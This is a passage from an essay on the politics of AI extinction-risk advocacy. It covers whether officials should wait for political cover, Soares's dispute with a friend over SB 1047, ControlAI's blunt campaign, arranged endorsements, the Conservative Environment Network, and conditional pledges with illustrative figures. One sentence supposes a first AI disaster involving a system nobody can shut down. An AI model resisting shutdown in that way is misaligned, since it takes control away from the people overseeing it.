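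The case for waiting also depends on how likely cover is to arrive in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early stand has a 10 percent chance of producing a law. A later attempt with cover has a 50 percent chance if nobody has tried before, but only 35 percent after an early failure. If *c* is the chance that cover arrives in time, waiting succeeds with probability 0.5*c*. Taking an early stand, and trying again with cover if it fails, succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35*c*. Waiting is better only if *c* is above about 0.54.

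At *c* = 0.8, waiting gives 40 percent and speaking now about 35 percent. At *c* = 0.5, waiting gives 25 percent and speaking now 26 percent. If speaking now also makes cover more likely, raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.7, it gives 32 percent.

### The case against waiting

Much of an official's cover consists of what other officials have already said, so if everyone waits for cover, no one speaks first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this kind of dependence in 1978 with an imagined crowd of 100 people. One person will act alone, another will act once one person has, another needs two, and so on up to someone who needs 99, so everyone ends up acting. If the person who needs one other instead needs two, only the first person acts, even though the crowd's attitudes have hardly changed.

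Some officials, including Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, didn't need anyone else's example to act. A more realistic danger than nobody going first is that too few officials do so to give the next one enough cover. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, were the only original sponsors of their bill. Who goes first can also matter as much as whether anyone does, because Sanders's support does little for a Republican who fears a primary challenge.

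The other argument against waiting is that an event large enough to give everyone cover may come too late. Soares and Yudkowsky write that there is probably no time to ease people into the subject over many years, starting with familiar problems and working up to superintelligence. Congress could take 17 months to pass an oil law after the Exxon Valdez spill because the spill itself was over. Legislators may not have that long if the first undeniable AI disaster is a system that nobody can shut down.

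Smaller events may come first, as the break-ins of summer 2026 did. But the smaller the event, the easier it is to dismiss, as Mike Johnson dismissed the September alarm. This argument is also weaker the further off the danger is. Someone who expects superintelligence in fifty years, or never, loses little by waiting for clearer evidence.

Officials who wait can still prepare. Hawley and Blumenthal could use the September alarm because their bill already existed. A nervous senator could draft a bill privately, find out which colleagues would join, and decide beforehand what kind of event would give enough cover to introduce it. Advocates have a weaker case for waiting because much of their work is supplying early signals, though they risk losing access to officials who find them too extreme.

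### Soares, his friend and SB 1047

Soares opposes both waiting and softening the message until officials seem ready for it. In his essay for MIRI, he recalls advising that SB 1047 should say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and should contain rules with real force. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that this advice was dead wrong. The friend thought the bill had been just slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been watered down a little more.

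Soares drew the opposite lesson from what Republicans in Washington were saying. Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance that it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares concluded from these remarks that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to capture the regulation of a normal young industry, and had not understood that it was about extinction. He also thinks listeners may sense something "fishy" in softened messages, because people who really believed that everyone was going to die would be unlikely to ask companies for annual reports.

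Soares's reading has problems. The remarks, as he quotes them, don't mention SB 1047, and neither senator had a vote on it. Newsom and the House Democrats who asked him for a veto understood that the bill was about catastrophic risk and opposed it anyway. Soares also undersells the bill when he describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. It would also have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

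Soares concedes that he and his friend each took the veto as support for what they already believed, so it "didn't actually discriminate between our views". The endorsements for his book later surprised the friend, who was still unsure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. Courage might not have worked in 2023 as it did in 2025.

A commenter under a forum copy of the MIRI essay agreed with the friend about 2023. The commenter had worked on a report written mostly that year and met strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI". The commenter found that by 2025 whole government offices took AGI seriously. Softening the language may therefore have been sensible in 2023 but a mistake by 2025. However, the words might have stayed unusable for longer if nobody had used them early.

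Another commenter asked who would have switched to supporting a stricter SB 1047, since the companies and investors lobbying against it certainly would not have. Soares replied that he had wanted a differently designed bill, aimed squarely at the risk of extinction. He recalled thinking that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted this might be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, his goals partly differed from those of his friend, who wanted a law, because Soares also wanted to change how people would discuss the next one.

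The commenter who disputed the stricter bill also thought Washington had become receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, not because advocates had become braver. Soares gave more credit to people who had spent years speaking plainly to Congress. AI improved during the same years that they were speaking to Congress, so the timing alone can't separate the two effects.

A third commenter compared AI to climate change, where an activist can demand an end to most emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. An advocate could likewise call for a ban on superintelligence and still support SB 53. Soares's advice allows this, because by courage he means stating the problem plainly, and he is happy to work with a skeptical senator where their interests overlap. People who are less certain than Soares can be just as plain, for example by saying that they put the risk at 5 percent.

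### Whether blunt warnings work

The best evidence for speaking bluntly about extinction comes from ControlAI. The person who devised its campaign plan wrote in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* in February 2026 that many experts had warned against raising extinction with politicians and had recommended "current issues" instead. By then, 112 British lawmakers had signed a statement that mentioned extinction. The experts were wrong to think that politicians would not tolerate the word, but the signatures don't show that a blunt campaign produces better laws than a cautious one.

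*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes nearly the opposite case, arguing that extinction is the least mobilizing subject to open with because people act on concrete harms close to home. It opens in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where a first-time candidate ran for local office amid a dispute over Project Jupiter, a planned data center. On this view, an organized public may be what keeps any regulation in force after it passes.

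The two approaches suit different audiences. A legislator who might write a law on frontier models needs to know what it is supposed to prevent, and a briefing on electricity prices would not help. Voters who have never thought about superintelligence may start with concerns about a nearby data center. But the remedies hardly overlap, as Soares and Yudkowsky point out, so a county can win its fight over a data center without making anyone safer from superintelligence.

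### When arranging endorsements becomes manipulation

An advocacy group might recruit a general and a bishop before it approaches a senator. This looks like manipulation, because voters see respected people reach the same view and may not know that one organization contacted all of them. The group can answer that it is only making existing agreement visible. If thirty senators are worried about AI risk but each thinks the others are calm, publishing their names corrects that mistake.

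This answer holds only if the endorsers already have the view or reach it freely, and if other people can find out who asked, who paid and how many refused. Ten endorsements from ten requests mean far more than ten from a thousand. Soares disclosed more of this than most campaigners do. He and Yudkowsky got few replies when they cold-emailed celebrities such as Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Nearly everyone they reached through slight personal connections responded well. But they lost track of their attempts, so nobody can calculate an overall success rate, and a senator who sees only the book's cover won't know about any of these results.

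Campaigning on one issue for the sake of another is harder to defend. ControlAI once ran a campaign against deepfakes, and a commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* called it misleading and guessed that the real aim was to slow AI down. The person who came up with the plan denied misleading anyone and defended the campaign on its merits, citing fraud and sexual images made without consent. An official who shared the commenter's suspicion would have good reason to discount the group's next warning, even if it was sincere.

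### Whether waiting for the public is an official's job

Elected officials may be right to wait for public support. On one view of representation, legislators should carry out their voters' wishes, and a member who imposes costly rules because of a private fear is overstepping the role. Edmund Burke gave the classic reply in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his hard work. He gave up the seat six years later when he faced defeat.

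The case for following voters is strongest if the warnings are wrong. Suppose an official hears twenty warnings of catastrophe in a career and only one is right. Acting on each immediately would mean nineteen needless laws. An official who waits until a warning has convinced people outside the group that issued it will pass fewer needless laws, but may act too late on the real danger.

Cover is an unreliable filter, however, because it can come from money and fame as well as from good evidence. The duty to follow voters also applies more to voting on a law than to speaking. Voters can't judge a danger that officials mention only in private. A senator could say, "I am worried about this, I don't yet know the remedy, and I want to hear from you before I vote for one." This would respect the voters' authority and still show other officials that a colleague is worried.

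### How long borrowed support lasts

An official who takes a position mainly because others hold it may drop it when they do. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of green-minded British Conservatives, seems to be a cautionary example. Cockburn reported in *Tory battle for net zero increasingly driving Conservative MPs to factionalism* that Jeremy Hunt had become the 133rd Conservative MP to join, and that members made up about half of the party's backbenchers. After the 2024 election, the network reportedly had 49 MPs.

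Lost seats could explain the whole fall in the network's membership. The Conservatives won 365 seats in 2019, and *New parliament considerably ‘greener’ than its predecessor, MP survey suggests* (2024) gives their 2024 total as 121. The network's share of the party's MPs rose from about 36 percent to 40 percent. If it had shrunk at the same rate as the party, it would have kept about 44 members rather than 49. The title of DeSmog's *Two Thirds of Anti-Net Zero Tories Wiped Out in UK Election* (2024) indicates that the network's opponents did no better. Some of the 49 may be new MPs who replaced members who quit the network, so the totals don't rule out defections.

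The Conservative Party's policy is a better sign of shallow support. Its 2024 manifesto still promised net zero emissions by 2050. In October 2025 the party's new leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which only five MPs had opposed in 2008, according to DeSmog. A position with that much cover had stopped being safe for Conservatives within two decades. But the Act was still in force when she spoke, so even shallow support can have lasting effects if legislators pass a law before the support fades.

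Support for ControlAI's statement has not yet produced a law and may be shallow. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* counted 35 MPs among the signatories and searched for what five of them, chosen at random, had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. The commenter found either nothing from the other four or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centers. In the same month, 33 MPs signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so the 35 signatures may reflect a general dislike of AI. Five is a small sample, though, and an MP can care about something without posting about it.

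Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The plan's originator replied that the aim was a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last. By that standard, the emergency-shutdown amendment that eleven MPs co-sponsored in March 2026 shows commitment better than the signature count does.

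### Pledges that depend on other people

An official who is afraid to go first could promise, "I will sign if twenty others do." In the worked example, speaking is worth 4 units to an official, and a successful attack would do 20 units of harm. The chance of a successful attack is 0.4 for a lone signer, 0.25 with ten others and 0.15 with twenty others.

| Other signers | Chance of a successful attack | Value of signing |
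|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
| Ten | 0.25 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Twenty | 0.15 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

If 25 such officials decide separately, none of them signs. If each secretly pledges to a trusted outsider to sign once 20 others have pledged, the outsider can publish all 25 names at once, and signing is worth at least 1 to each of them. If only 18 pledge, the outsider publishes nothing and no one suffers.

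The scheme depends on secrecy. Suppose that if too few officials pledge, there is a 10 percent chance that an official's pledge leaks, leaving them as exposed as a lone signer. If *r* is the chance of getting enough pledges, pledging is worth *r* − 0.4(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is above 29 percent. If the chance of a leak is 50 percent, *r* has to be above 67 percent.

The House of Representatives already has a similar device without the secrecy. A discharge petition can force a bill to the floor against the speaker's wishes, but only once 218 members have signed. The House has published signers' names since 1993, so a Republican who signed one for an AI bill in September 2026 would have openly defied Speaker Johnson without knowing whether enough others would sign.

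A pledge that depends only on how many officials join may also set the wrong condition. Twenty Democrats would not protect a Republican, who might do better to ask for ten members of each party. The pledge should refer to a fixed text, or officials may end up promising to support different bills. Like any other form of permission, a pledge can't make officials concerned about AI risk if they aren't already.

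Conditional demands are also hard to rally people around. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites asking chief executives to pause AI development if everyone else does too, and says such hedged demands "can only rally so many people". An executive could accept the demand knowing that a rival would refuse, and a senator could likewise ask for sixty co-signers when only thirty are likely. A deadline would make this harder, especially if the senator also promised to explain their own view publicly should too few colleagues join by then.
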